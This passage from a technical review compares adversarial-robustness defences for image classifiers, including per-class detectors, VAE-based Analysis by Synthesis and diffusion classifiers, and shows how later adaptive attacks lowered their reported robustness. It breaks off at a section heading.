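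But Wang and colleagues also warn against strictly separating benign and adversarial images. They argue that a network given a hard label for each kind may memorise the attack used in training, and they report a toy experiment in which this happened. The MNIST results fit that warning, because the cluster-separation detector, trained on ℓ∞ attacks, performed well against PGD with a larger ℓ∞ budget but did worse than the ablation when the attacker could change 25 pixels freely. On CIFAR10, however, the detector also beat the ablation under the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, which does not fit the warning.

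### A related defence under later attack

No independent test of the cluster-separation detector appears to exist. The closest evidence concerns the defence that Wang and colleagues built on their own argument. It pairs every class with a dummy class, so a ten-class network has twenty outputs. Training teaches the network to assign adversarial images mainly to the dummy partner of their true class, with the true class as an acceptable alternative. If the network predicts a dummy class at test time, the system returns the corresponding original class, so a cat image that an attack moves into the dummy cat class is still labelled a cat.

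AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks, left the defence with 58.61% accuracy on CIFAR10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, showed that this figure was misleading. AutoAttack tries to lower the score of the true class relative to all others, and the easiest way to do that is to raise the score of its dummy partner. Yu and colleagues' attack instead lowers both scores together, dividing its effort according to which is higher. With K original classes and raw scores z, the weight on the true class y is

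$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y-z_{y+K})}},$$

and the dummy class gets 1 − α, where c controls how sharply the attack switches between them. The accuracy fell to 29.52%. It took the new attack only three steps to do more damage than AutoAttack had done in 4,900. Two other versions of the defence fell from 50.18% to 39.83% and from 57.18% to 31.32%.

These numbers do not carry over to the cluster-separation detector, because Joe and colleagues avoided the mistake that Yu and colleagues exposed. Their attacks aim at the centre of a wrong class, so an image that ends up at the origin counts as a failure. But the attack can still be drawn towards the origin on the way. Yu and colleagues lowered accuracy from 32.01% to 29.52%, their lowest figure, by also attacking each wrong class in turn with ten times as many steps. The untargeted attack on the cluster-separation detector always moves towards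 the nearest wrong centre, and the published tests include no attack that tries all nine wrong classes and keeps the best result for each image.

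## One adversarially trained detector per class

The cluster-separation results do not include an attack on each wrong class in turn, but such a test exists for a close relative of the two-latent-space detector. In *GAT*, Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (2019) trained a separate detector for each class to distinguish clean images of that class from attacked images of all the others. Joe and colleagues trained their VAEs on the same contrast a few months later. Yin and colleagues' detectors are ordinary neural networks with a single output and no latent codes, decoder or prior, so weaknesses that appear in both designs are unlikely to come from the VAE.

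### Attacking only the negative examples

Let h_k(x) be the raw score of the detector for class k. The logistic function σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)) turns this score into a probability that x is a clean image of class k. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\notin k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}-\log\big(1-\sigma(h_k(x+\delta))\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\in k}\big[-\log\sigma(h_k(x))\big].$$

PGD searches for the maximum in the left-hand term. Suppose the detector for 3s gives a clean 7 a score of −3, for a loss of 0.05, and PGD raises the score to −1. Training uses the attacked 7, so the loss is 0.31. A clean 3 with a score of 2 has a loss of 0.13, and PGD does not change it.

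The method is also called asymmetrical adversarial training because of this asymmetry, which follows from how the system uses the detectors. The detector for 3s matters only when the system is about to answer "3". The image is then either a real 3 or something else that passes as a 3, and only the latter can produce a wrong answer. An attacker who perturbs a real 3 until the detector rejects it causes a refusal, which Yin and colleagues do not count as an error. Training needs no clean 7s either, because the maximum includes the case δ = 0, so the loss on an attacked 7 is at least as large as the loss on a clean one.

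Yin and colleagues started from an objective that also required the attacked image to fool a separate classifier into predicting class k. They dropped this condition because it complicates the search. Without it, the maximum can only increase, so training minimises an upper bound on the original loss.

The left-hand term's derivative with respect to the score is σ(h), which is close to 1 when the detector confidently accepts an attacked image. The term therefore has a strong gradient for correcting this error, unlike the penalties in the two-latent-space detector's printed loss, so the printed formula trains the detectors to separate the two groups.

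What the detectors learn still depends on the attack used in training. In one CIFAR10 experiment with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, Yin and colleagues trained a detector on PGD attacks with steps of 1/255. Its AUC was 0.997 against ten steps of 0.5/255, but only 0.885 against forty steps of 0.1/255. A detector trained with steps of 0.5/255 had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.989 in the same two tests. The first detector had apparently learned from the larger steps to recognise coarse perturbations, and within a hundred iterations it could separate its own training attacks perfectly.

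### Two classifiers with a reject option

Yin and colleagues combined the detectors in two ways. The integrated classifier gets a label k from an ordinary, undefended classifier and rejects the image if h_k(x) is below a threshold T. The generative classifier needs no other network. It predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is below T:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_k h_k(x),\qquad\text{reject if }\ h_{\hat y}(x)<T.$$

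The name "generative" comes from reading each detector as an unnormalised model of the images in its class,

$$p(x|k)=\frac{e^{h_k(x)}}{C_k},\qquad C_k=\int e^{h_k(x)}\,dx.$$

Nobody can compute the constants C_k, so Yin and colleagues assume that they are all equal and that all classes are equally common. Under these assumptions, the most probable class is the one with the highest score. The training loss does not make the constants equal, however. If the detector for 3s gives an image a score of 2.0 and the detector for 8s gives it 1.5, the system classifies the image as a 3, but a difference of 1 between the logarithms of the two constants could make 8 the more probable class.

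The density reading is doubtful for another reason. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, as in the training batches, a binary detector minimises its loss when its score equals the logarithm of the ratio of the density of clean images of class k to that of the attacked images it trained on. A high score can therefore mean that an image is typical of class k or only that it is unlike the training attacks. The classifier doesn't depend on the density reading, because picking the highest score is also the usual way to combine one-versus-the-rest detectors.

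Some empirical evidence supports this. When Yin and colleagues started from noise and changed the image to raise one detector's score, recognisable features of that detector's class appeared. In *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later developed adversarial training into a method for robust classification and image generation in a single model.

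### The original results

On MNIST, Yin and colleagues trained four sets of ten detectors, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 and 0.5 and ℓ2 budgets of 2.5 and 5.0. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, every detector had an AUC above 0.994 under 200 steps of PGD. They repeated the attack from 50 random starting points on only one detector, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, and the repeats made almost no difference.

They also measured how far an attacker had to move an image to get it accepted under a wrong label, with the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images. The mean ℓ2 distortion on MNIST was 4.40 for the generative classifier trained at 0.3 and 5.65 for the one trained at 0.5. The best earlier figure was 3.68, from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors. On CIFAR10, the mean distortion rose from 1.1 to 1.5.

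The 5.65 figure is less reliable than the others. The attack failed on about 5% of images even with no limit on distortion, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. A better search might also have found smaller perturbations for the images where the attack succeeded.

The generative classifier seemed more robust than ordinary adversarially trained classifiers to attacks with larger budgets than those used in training. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST classifier, trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, misclassified 8% of attacked images at that budget and 94% at 0.4, while the generative classifier remained fairly robust at 0.4. The cluster-separation detector later showed a similar advantage at 0.4, also under its designers' own attacks.

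Detection was harder on CIFAR10, where AUCs ranged from 0.79 to 0.96 across classes. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that was already 95% accurate on clean images, using 40 steps of PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They selected the best versions by their performance on the test set, and state that they therefore make no claim about how well the results generalise. The main test of different PGD settings includes only two detectors, with AUCs of about 0.92 and 0.95. It leaves out the weakest detector, which an attacker who can choose the wrong label would target.

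Yin and colleagues designed attacks on the complete system using knowledge of its detectors. On MNIST, the integrated classifier caught every attack aimed only at its undefended part. They then adapted Carlini and Wagner's method for attacking a classifier and a detector together, but the search tended to get stuck, with the image repeatedly crossing the classifier's decision boundary while the detector's score stayed very low. Their replacement worked much better. It attacked the classifier until it gave a wrong label and only then raised the detectors' scores.

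### What the original attack missed

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose this defence because its designers seemed to have done everything right. At first, Tramèr and colleagues expected it to withstand their attacks. The defence is simple and has no obvious source of obfuscated gradients. Yin and colleagues had also tested it with an adaptive attack, but that attack had a flawed objective.

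Once the undefended classifier gave a wrong label, the attack on the integrated classifier maximised

$$\max_{i\neq y}h_i(x'),$$

the highest score from any detector other than the one for the true class y. But the system consults only the detector for the predicted class. Suppose a perturbed ship is labelled "cat", and the cat detector gives it −2 while the truck detector gives it 1. The attack then works on the truck score, which has no effect on the outcome, and the cat detector still rejects the image.

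Yin and colleagues used the same formula throughout their attack on the generative classifier, where it fails in a different way. If a dog image has a dog score of 4 and a cat score of 1, raising both by 5 increases the objective (here the cat score) from 1 to 6, but the system still classifies the image as a dog. Even a perfect optimiser could therefore maximise this objective without causing a misclassification.

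An obvious repair for the integrated classifier is to raise the score of whichever class the undefended classifier currently predicts. Tramèr and colleagues considered this and rejected it, because the prediction can switch from one wrong class to another during the search, wasting the effort spent on the earlier detector. They fixed a target class t instead. With Z for the undefended classifier's raw scores and a small margin κ, they maximised

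$$L(x',t)=\begin{cases}Z_t(x')-\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x')&\text{if this is below }\kappa,\\ h_t(x')&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The attack first makes the classifier predict t and then targets only the detector for t. The margin keeps the wrong label from flipping back too easily. For the generative classifier, the attack replaces Z with h, so that it first raises the target detector's score above all the others and then keeps raising it. The attack runs 100 steps of PGD for each of the nine wrong classes and keeps the best result for each image.

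The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%. Under Yin and colleagues' definition of an error, robust accuracy is the share of images that are not both misclassified and accepted after the attack.

| Classifier | Original attack | Attack on each wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

The option to reject brought no net benefit here. In Yin and colleagues' tests at the same budget, Mądry and colleagues' classifier was right on 47% of attacked images without rejecting any. A somewhat stronger attack might lower that figure too, but Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the generative classifier is less robust than ordinary adversarial training.

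The new attack also used 900 steps per image, compared with 20 in the original CIFAR10 tests. The extra steps alone probably explain little of the drop, because increasing PGD from 20 to 500 steps lowered the AUCs of the two detectors in the original test by less than 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues do not report how much of the drop came from the new objective and how much from trying every class.

They doubt that a better attack would reduce the accuracy much further, since doubling the steps to 200 and adding ten random restarts lowered it by only one percentage point. They also see the detectors' interpretable images as evidence for the defence. Joe and colleagues offer the same kind of evidence for the two-latent-space detector. Yet the robust accuracy of Yin and colleagues' defence fell by about a third in one version and almost two thirds in the other.

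The original claim of 55% was plausible. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* proves that anyone with unlimited computing time could turn a detector that is robust at a budget ε into a similarly robust classifier at ε/2. The claim therefore implied a classifier with roughly 55% robust accuracy at 4/255. Mądry and colleagues' classifier was 87% accurate on clean images and 47% at 8/255, so it may well have exceeded 55% at half that budget. Checking whether the implied accuracy was implausibly high would therefore not have revealed the error.

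### Which weaknesses a VAE would share

Using one detector per class lets the attacker choose which detector to fool. Yin and colleagues argue that the detectors' errors are independent, so training each detector well makes the whole system accurate. This works for a fixed set of attacked images, because each image goes to exactly one detector. But with ten classes, an attacker can try all nine wrong ones and needs only one detector to fail. If each detector would fail on 5% of images, the attacker succeeds on 37% of them when the failures are statistically independent, and on 5% if all nine detectors fail on the same images. The number of possible targets grows with the number of classes, and so does the computation needed for training. On a version of ImageNet with merged categories, Yin and colleagues trained and tested only a detector for dogs, citing limited computing resources.

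Adding a decoder and a prior would not remove this weakness, because the two-latent-space detector also sends each image to the VAE of its predicted class, and the attacker can choose that class. The evasion term in Joe and colleagues' attack depends on the vulnerable code of the predicted class, so the attack avoids the mistake in Yin and colleagues' attack on the integrated classifier. But Tramèr and colleagues rejected essentially the same repair because the predicted class can change during an untargeted search. No published test of the two-latent-space detector targets one wrong class at a time, so the published attack success ratios may be too low for this reason alone.

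Both designs also have a weakness because only the negative examples are attacked during training. The detector for 7s never trains on perturbed 7s, so its score may drop sharply when an attacker perturbs one. In the generative classifier, this makes it easier for a wrong class to get the highest score. In the two-latent-space design, an attacker can try to push a 7's robust code away from the origin. Tramèr and colleagues suggest adversarially training all the detectors on every image, but they don't report testing this, and it would bring back the harder task of recognising a perturbed 7 as a 7.

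The integrated classifier's lower robustness has a separate cause, its undefended classifier. An attacker can easily make that network predict the target class t, and then has to fool only the detector for t. In the generative classifier, the target's score must also exceed the other nine scores. The generative classifier can also use a higher threshold than the integrated one without rejecting more benign images, because the highest of its ten scores is never below the score of the class that the undefended network picks. The two-latent-space detector resembles the generative classifier in this respect, since its labels come from the VAEs themselves.

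A prior would make scores easier to compare between classes. Yin and colleagues' detectors have no common scale, whereas the KL term pulls the benign codes of every class towards the same Gaussian. If training succeeds, a robust code 3 units from the origin is about equally unusual in the VAE for 3s and the VAE for 8s. This makes the codes comparable, but not the images they encode.

In the two-latent-space design, the decoder affects only training. The system never compares a test input with its reconstruction, so an attacker can ignore the decoder. Scoring the reconstruction would constrain the image itself, because an attacked 7 would then pass as a 3 only if the decoder for 3s could closely reconstruct it, including whatever remained of the 7.

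## One variational autoencoder per class, trained on clean images only

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) had already built a classifier that scores reconstructions when Joe and colleagues designed their detector. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, they trained one VAE per digit, using only clean images of that digit. They then gave each image they classified the label of the VAE that could best account for it. Their method, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), has no vulnerable code or adversarial cluster and uses no attacks during training, so it is a useful check on whether the adversarial images in the other designs are necessary.

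ABS is based on the idea that a picture of a bus should contain the features of a bus, and that a model able to generate buses can be used to check for them. If all classes are equally common, then by Bayes' rule the most probable class is the one with the highest p(x|c), the probability of the image x given the class c. ABS has no separate classifier, unlike PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, which used generative models to clean up the image and then passed it to an ordinary classifier that was as easy to fool as before.

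### Searching for a code

Nobody can compute p(x|c) exactly for a VAE, so ABS uses the ELBO as the class score. The usual way to compute it is to run the encoder and decode the resulting code. Schott and colleagues use the encoder only in training, because an attacker can mislead it. At test time, ABS searches for the best code directly:

$$\ell_c(x)=\max_z\Big[-\frac{\|x-G_c(z)\|^2}{2s^2}-\frac{\|z\|^2}{2}\Big]+\text{constant}.$$

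Here G_c(z) is the image the class-c decoder produces from the code z, and s² is the assumed variance of the pixel noise. The second term is the part of the KL divergence that depends on z when the width of the code distribution is fixed.

The codes have eight dimensions, as in Joe and colleagues' MNIST model. For each VAE, ABS tries 8,000 random codes, picks the best one and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. With ten digits, it compares the input with 80,000 decoded images before the gradient steps begin.

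With no encoder to attack, an attacker has to change how well each class's decoder can match the image. An attacked 7 is classified as a 3 only if the decoder for 3s can produce a closer match to it than the decoder for 7s can, after allowing for how unusual the codes are.

### From two bounds to a decision

Suppose that there are only two classes, 3 and 8, and that s² = 0.5, so the squared error enters the score unchanged. For some image, the search in the VAE for 3s finds a code of squared length 4 whose drawing has a squared error of 10. The best code in the VAE for 8s has a squared length of 2 and an error of 16. Leaving out the constant, the scores are

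$$\ell_3=-10-2=-12,\qquad \ell_8=-16-1=-17,$$

so ABS labels the image a 3.

To get a confidence as well, Schott and colleagues scale the scores by a factor a, exponentiate them and add a small offset b:

$$p(c|x)=\frac{e^{a\ell_c(x)}+b}{\sum_k\big(e^{a\ell_k(x)}+b\big)}.$$

They set a = 440 and b = 0.000039. These values only make sense if the scores are small numbers, such as averages over the 784 pixels. If they are averages, −12 becomes −0.0153, −17 becomes −0.0217, and the image is classified as a 3 with a confidence of 0.92. Without the offset, the confidence would be 0.94.

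The offset matters more for images that belong to no class. Random static might score −112 in one VAE and −117 in the other. The difference is still 5, so without the offset ABS would classify the static as a 3 with a confidence of 0.94. With the offset, both exponentials are negligible next to b and the confidence falls to 0.50, equivalent to guessing between two classes. Schott and colleagues tested this by starting from noise and altering the image until a model was at least 90% confident of a chosen digit. The undefended network and Mądry and colleagues' classifier both reached that confidence on unrecognisable images, but ABS did not. Adding the same kind of offset to ordinary networks did not help.

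A second version, Binary ABS, first rounds every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. It also multiplies each class score by a learned constant between 0.96 and 1.06 to recover some accuracy.

### A lower bound on the perturbation

Because the score depends on a distance between images, Schott and colleagues could calculate how far an attacker must move a given image. Let r be the distance from the clean image to its reconstruction in the correct VAE, and z the code of that reconstruction. Let d_c be the distance from the clean image to the closest image that the decoder of a wrong class c can draw. After a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε, the old reconstruction is at most r + ε away, and the wrong decoder can get no closer than d_c − ε. Even if the wrong decoder needs no unusual code, the label is safe as long as

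$$(r+\varepsilon)^2+s^2\|z\|^2<(d_c-\varepsilon)^2,$$

which means

$$\varepsilon<\frac{d_c^2-r^2-s^2\|z\|^2}{2\,(d_c+r)}.$$

When the code term is small, this is about half the difference between the two distances. In the example, r is √10 = 3.16. If every drawing of an 8 is at least 3.9 from the image, an attacker needs an ℓ2 perturbation of at least 0.23.

On the MNIST test set, the average ℓ2 bound was 0.69 for ABS and 0.60 for Binary ABS. Schott and colleagues compare these with a bound of 0.48 that Hein and Andriushchenko obtained for another network in 2017. A change of 0.69 is too small to turn one pixel from black to white, so the guarantee is modest. Under ℓ∞, the median bound for ABS was 0.06.

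The calculation assumes that the search finds the closest image the wrong decoder can produce. If it misses a closer one, d_c is too large and so is the bound. Schott and colleagues argue that a brute-force search in eight smooth dimensions rarely misses by much, and the averages varied by only about 0.005 between random seeds. The bound also assumes that the correct class's old code is still available after the attack, but the deployed program has to find that code, or a better one, from new random starting points. The bound therefore holds for a version of ABS with perfect search, and for the deployed version only as far as its search succeeds.

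### Results on MNIST by norm

Schott and colleagues attacked each model with many methods and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. The models never reject an image. Each cell below gives the median size of that perturbation, followed by the model's accuracy against perturbations up to a fixed size.

| Model | ℓ2, budget 1.5 | ℓ∞, budget 0.3 | ℓ0, budget 12 |
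|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
| Binary ABS | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |
| Mądry | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| Undefended network | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Undefended network, rounded pixels | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% | 10 / 34% |

ABS and Binary ABS both reach 99.0% accuracy on clean images, compared with 98.8% for Mądry and colleagues' classifier. Schott and colleagues claim state-of-the-art robustness under all three norms, but they need two models to achieve it. ABS has by far the best ℓ2 result but almost no accuracy left at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Binary ABS is strong under ℓ∞ and ℓ0 and about matches adversarial training under ℓ2. A defender has to deploy one of the two, and an attacker can then choose the norm under which that model is weaker.

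Rounding explains much of the difference. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, an attacker can flip a rounded pixel only if its original brightness lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Rounding alone raises the undefended network from 0% to 64%. Under ℓ2, rounding helps the attacker instead. A budget of 1.5 can turn two pixels completely from black to white, or it can brighten nine black pixels to 0.5, which Binary ABS then rounds to white.

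ABS without rounding is weak against ℓ∞ attacks because its score uses squared error, which ties it to the ℓ2 norm. A change of 0.23 at every pixel has an ℓ2 norm of 6.4, far more than the 2.3 at which half the images are misclassified.

The comparison with adversarial training is also limited because Mądry and colleagues trained their classifier only against ℓ∞ attacks. Under ℓ2 attacks, copying the label of the most similar training image beats their classifier by 53% to 35%. The results show that ABS is less tied to one kind of attack than that classifier, but not that it would beat a network trained on ℓ2 attacks. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the budget of 0.3 favours adversarial training because the classifier was trained with that budget. At 0.35, Binary ABS would be well ahead.

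Schott and colleagues also show adversarial images for randomly chosen digits, each made with the smallest perturbation that any attack found. The images for ABS tend to look like something between two digits. They are better evidence than Joe and colleagues' pictures, although Schott and colleagues do not report asking people to label the images either.

### Attacks designed for the model

Because ABS searches over codes, an attacker has no ready-made gradient, and Schott and colleagues concede that this might give ABS an unfair advantage. They tried to compensate by using attacks that need no gradient from the model, such as the boundary attack, and others that estimate gradients numerically by changing one pixel at a time. For ℓ0, they wrote the pointwise attack, which adds black and white specks until the label changes, then restores pixels one by one while the label stays wrong.

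They also designed an attack specifically for ABS, called Latent Descent. It finds the most probable wrong class, reconstructs the current image with that class's VAE, and moves the image one hundredth of the way towards the reconstruction. It repeats this until the label changes, then uses binary search to shrink the perturbation. Latent Descent was nevertheless weaker than standard attacks. ABS kept 85% accuracy under it at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, compared with 83% under the boundary attack. Binary ABS kept 97%, compared with 41% under a general-purpose attack that used numerical gradients.

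A closer look at the score suggests why. If the search has found the best code, a small movement of that code no longer changes the score, so the gradient with respect to the image is simply (G_c(z) − x)/s². To make a wrong class c overtake the correct class y, the attacker should raise the difference between their scores, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_x(\ell_c-\ell_y)=\frac{G_c(z_c)-G_y(z_y)}{s^2}.$$

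This direction changes only the features that differ between the two reconstructions. Latent Descent moves towards G_c(z_c), so part of its change to the image removes handwriting quirks that neither VAE can reproduce.

Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, built a stronger white-box attack. It runs the search to its end, backs up five steps from the solution and then descends again, recording every step so that it can calculate how the code changes with the image. An outer loop minimises the size of the perturbation, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack. They tested the attack with 100 images on versions of ABS that they had trained to separate 3s from 5s, and compared it with a form of Latent Descent that had the same outer loop.

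| Code dimensions | Mean ℓ2 perturbation, new attack | Latent Descent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The table converts their pixel range from [−1, 1] to the usual [0, 1]. The new attack needs perturbations about a quarter smaller, and they look less blurred. The figures can't be compared with the median of 2.3 in the original tests, because the attacker there could aim for any of nine wrong digits. Chen and colleagues still consider ABS about as robust as adversarial training. The earlier attacks made ABS look more robust than it is, but by much less than the original attack did for Yin and colleagues' detectors.

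Their results also show that a better generative model can be a worse defence. The VAE for 3s reproduces the attacked 5s poorly with eight latent dimensions but well with 32, even though it was never trained on a 5. Chen and colleagues describe regions of the latent space whose codes produce images outside the training distribution as holes. They tried to keep the search away from rare codes, but this brought no significant gain. A more flexible decoder reduces d_c, the distance in the lower bound that protects the image.

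### Why photographs are harder

In a preliminary test on CIFAR10, ABS classified only 54% of clean images correctly. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) got a similar result with a flow model in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*. A flow model transforms an image into a code by reversible steps, so it gives the image's exact likelihood, while a VAE gives only a bound. Trained on likelihood alone, their model was 97% accurate on MNIST but 57% accurate on CIFAR10.

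The likelihood objective hardly rewards a model for using the label. It splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(x,y)=-\log p(x)-\log p(y|x).$$

The first part takes about 10,700 bits for a CIFAR10 image at the 3.47 bits per colour value that the model achieved. The second part takes only log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits if the model assigns equal probability to ten classes regardless of the image. Training can therefore improve the likelihood more by modelling grass or sky slightly better than by learning to tell a horse from a deer. Fetaya and colleagues raised the accuracy to 84% by giving the classification loss more weight, but this made the likelihood somewhat worse. Even with an accurate model, a wrong label does not make the log-likelihood anomalously low. A gap of 14 between classes is enough for a confidence of 99.999%, while log-likelihoods run into the thousands and vary by far more than 14 from one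 image to the next.

ABS has the same weakness, as the toy example shows. If the 3 is on a textured background that adds 200 to the squared error in both VAEs, the scores still differ by 5, so the label stays the same. But r rises from 3.16 to 14.49, the distance to the nearest 8 rises from 3.9 to 14.67, and the guaranteed perturbation shrinks from 0.23 to 0.055.

Fetaya and colleagues ran nearly this experiment. They replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR10 photographs. The pixels that identify the digit were still there, and the model still reached 98% accuracy, but its likelihoods now behaved as they did on CIFAR10. They tested this by gradually blending one real image into another of a different class. On plain MNIST, the likelihood dropped in between, and the detector accepted every intermediate image for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR10, it accepted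 every intermediate image for all 1,179 pairs, and the blends were on average slightly more likely than the real photographs.

An attacker can use this. Fetaya and colleagues adapted the boundary attack to count a rejected image as a failure and to start from a real image of the target class, so that the search could pass through the blends. On CIFAR10, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.13, the attack always changed the label and evaded the detector, even though the detector was strict enough to reject 21% of clean images. On MNIST, with a limit of 1.5, it never succeeded. An adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack evaded the CIFAR10 detector at most 6% of the time, so testing with that attack alone would have made the model look robust. Fetaya and colleagues point out that the original CIFAR10 evaluation of the GBZ classifier, another VAE defence, did not include the boundary attack.

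A more accurate generative model might fix these failures, but Fetaya and colleagues prove that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee it. Their counterexample places nearly all images of class 0 in a thin shell around a ball of radius 1, and a small share inside the ball. Class 1 lies mostly far away, with an even smaller share inside the ball. The model fits class 1 perfectly, but it spreads the probability for class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell.

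In many dimensions, this is a tiny error. In 784 dimensions, a shell 0.05 thick holds all but about one part in 4 × 10¹⁶ of the combined volume. Suppose 0.1% of class 0 and 0.0001% of class 1 lie inside the ball. The odds are 1,000 to 1 that a point in the ball belongs to class 0, but the model's odds favour class 1 by about 40 billion to 1. The KL divergence between data and model is only about 0.015. But nearly half of all data points lie in the shell, and an attacker can push any of them into the ball by moving it a distance of 0.05. The likelihood rises as the point moves, so a detector that relies on likelihood won't flag the change. The example is artificial, and the geometry of real photographs may make such attacks harder, but it refutes the argument that a sufficiently good likelihood model must detect attacks.

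Attempts to extend ABS have focused on what the decoder can generate and how to compare its output with the input. Ju and Wagner's E-ABS (2020) aims for more reliable class likelihoods on unfamiliar images. They report better robustness than both ABS and adversarial training on photographed house numbers and traffic signs, though these are still simple, standardised shapes. *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, a Berkeley thesis, identifies obstacles in both areas on CIFAR10 and ImageNet. Overly powerful generators reconstruct images from outside their training distribution, and the choice of similarity measure becomes critical. Squared error is adequate for a white digit on black, but shifting a cat by a few pixels can produce a larger squared error than replacing it with a dog in the same position.

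### Comparing classes with a diffusion model

Diffusion models offer a much stronger generator. Such a model learns to remove noise from images. Training takes a clean image x, mixes it with Gaussian noise η so that noise accounts for a share v of the variance,

$$x_v=\sqrt{1-v}\;x+\sqrt{v}\;\eta,$$

and teaches a network n to predict the noise from the mixture, the noise level and the class label c. This objective is also an ELBO. With a suitable weight w for each noise level,

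$$\log p(x|c)\;\ge\;-\,\mathbb{E}_{v,\eta}\Big[w(v)\,\|\eta-n(x_v,v,c)\|^2\Big]+\text{constant}.$$

To classify a photograph as a cat or a dog, a diffusion classifier adds noise to it, has the network predict that noise once with the label "cat" and once with "dog", and repeats this at many noise levels. It then picks the label with the smaller average error. This is the ABS rule with a different bound, and it needs no search over codes. Using the same noise for both labels cancels much of the error unrelated to the class, such as error from a complicated background.

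Some evidence suggests that diffusion classifiers rely on the right features. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2024) reports that the text-to-image model Imagen, used as a classifier, almost always goes by shape when shape and texture conflict (a shape bias of 99%). It also reports near-human accuracy on images unlike the training data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* suggests that the generative objective forces a model to account for the whole input, so it cannot rely on one convenient cue. Fetaya and colleagues blame this same property for weak classification, because most of the input has no bearing on the label. A stronger generator may make the property a net benefit, but good performance on unusual images is little evidence of robustness to images optimised to cause an error.

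*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023), by Huanran Chen and colleagues, makes the main claim about attacks. Their classifier first adjusts the input to make it more probable under the diffusion model, then compares the classes. On CIFAR10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they report 75.67% accuracy under adaptive attacks, almost five percentage points above the best adversarially trained network at the time. The diffusion model was trained on noisy images but not on adversarial ones.

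If that figure is right, adversarial data are unnecessary even for small photographs. But it comes from the designers' own attacks. The 55% for Yin and colleagues' generative classifier also came from its designers' attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues later reduced it to 37%. A diffusion classifier is also unusually hard to attack. Its score is an average over random noise, so an attacker needs expectation over transformation, and each sample requires a pass through a large network for every class. Adjusting the input first adds another long computation. Athalye and colleagues found that randomness and long computations can each make attacks fail even when the defence isn't robust. A convincing test would give the attacker exact gradients through the whole computation, many noise samples per step and a separate attempt for each wrong class.

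### Are adversarial training images necessary?

On MNIST, ABS keeps 80% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 without training on any attacks, and for half the images, none of eight ℓ2 attacks succeeds with a perturbation smaller than 2.3. The cluster-separation detector trained on new attacks in every batch and could reject suspicious images, yet it let through 57% of Carlini-Wagner attacks at an ℓ2 budget of 2.0. The attacks differ, so these results cannot rank the two defences, but they give no evidence that the adversarial cluster provides anything that clean data cannot.

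Training on attacks did help against the attacks used in training. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, adaptive PGD succeeded against the cluster-separation detector only 1% of the time, whereas ABS had an accuracy of 8%. A designer who trains without adversarial images has to specify in some other way which changes to an image should not change its label. ABS does this implicitly through squared error, and Binary ABS does it through rounding.

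That substitute works for digits because nearly everything in the picture depends on the class. For photographs, a likelihood model needs more information about which differences matter, and adversarial images can provide it. *Generative Robust Classification* (2022) argues that existing density models cannot give low likelihoods to adversarial images of the wrong class. It therefore trains a density model for each class adversarially, and reports clean and robust accuracies comparable to those of the best adversarially trained classifiers. It keeps the generative decision rule of ABS but does not train on clean images alone.

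None of these comparisons isolates the effect of adversarial data in the two-latent-space detector. That detector differs from ABS in its training images, but it also uses its encoders at test time and does not use the reconstruction. An informative experiment would replace Joe and colleagues' encoders with a search over codes and train the modified detector twice, once with adversarial images and once without.

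## Two variational autoencoder defences retested by other researchers

Two other VAE defences from 2018 use both the encoder and the decoder at test time, unlike ABS and the two-latent-space detector, and other researchers have since attacked them. The defence in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Losalka and Black, 2018) rejects an image if its code is far from every class's cluster or if its reconstruction looks different from the image. The defence in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2018) chooses the class label that has the highest joint probability with the image under the model. Each group attacked its own defence with full knowledge of how it worked and concluded that it resisted the attacks.

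### One cluster per class and two thresholds

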